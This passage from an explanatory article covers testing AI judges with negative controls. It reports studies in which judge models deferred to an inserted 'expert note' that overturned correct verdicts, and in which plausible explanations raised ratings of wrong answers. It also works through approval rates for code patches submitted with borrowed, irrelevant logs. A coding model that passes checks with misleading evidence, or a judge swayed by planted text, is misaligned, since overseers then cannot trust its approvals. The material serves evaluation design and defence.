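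Explanations can still suggest causes to test. Brown and colleagues had three models compare the judges' written work with and without the expert note. The two Claude judges reached the right conclusion in writing and then deferred to the note in 67% and 75% of the cases where the note overturned a correct verdict. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been copied but failed the work anyway. The written record suggests deference, but the evidence that the note changed the verdicts comes from running the judges with and without it.

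### From the test to deployment

A control result applies to the configuration the investigator tested. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared ten reasoning models on 600 question-answer pairs. More detailed prompts reduced leniency by 28.9 points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points, but such choices rarely affected accuracy. A company that changes its prompt and checks only accuracy may therefore not notice that its old control results no longer apply.

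A negative control also has to be presented in the same way as the text it is compared with. Brown and colleagues' expert note had about half as much effect when placed in the middle of the agent's record as it did in the judge's instructions. In Cai and colleagues' study, plausible explanations raised the ratings of wrong answers by about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Merging each answer and its explanation into one text increased the effect to between 0.20 and 0.23.

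The judges that plausible explanations swayed most in Cai and colleagues' main test also tended to be swayed most on a new set of image questions (rank correlation 0.77). But GPT-5.6 Luna, which had seemed resistant in the main test, was swayed on the new set, so resistance on one set of items is weak evidence of resistance on another.

The mix of items can change the overall approval rate even if the judge stays the same. Suppose a judge approves 60% of small patches with borrowed logs and 20% of large ones. A test with equal numbers of each gives an overall rate of 40%. If 90% of a company's patches are small and the rates for each size stay the same, a test on its patches would give 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56%.

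That 56% is still the approval rate when every log is irrelevant. It does not measure how often the company's logs are irrelevant or how many approved patches are wrong. To find out, the company has to randomly sample approved patches from live use, check whether each log belongs to its patch, and have someone determine whether the code is correct. It should repeat this as the coding model changes, especially if the judge's approvals help train that model.
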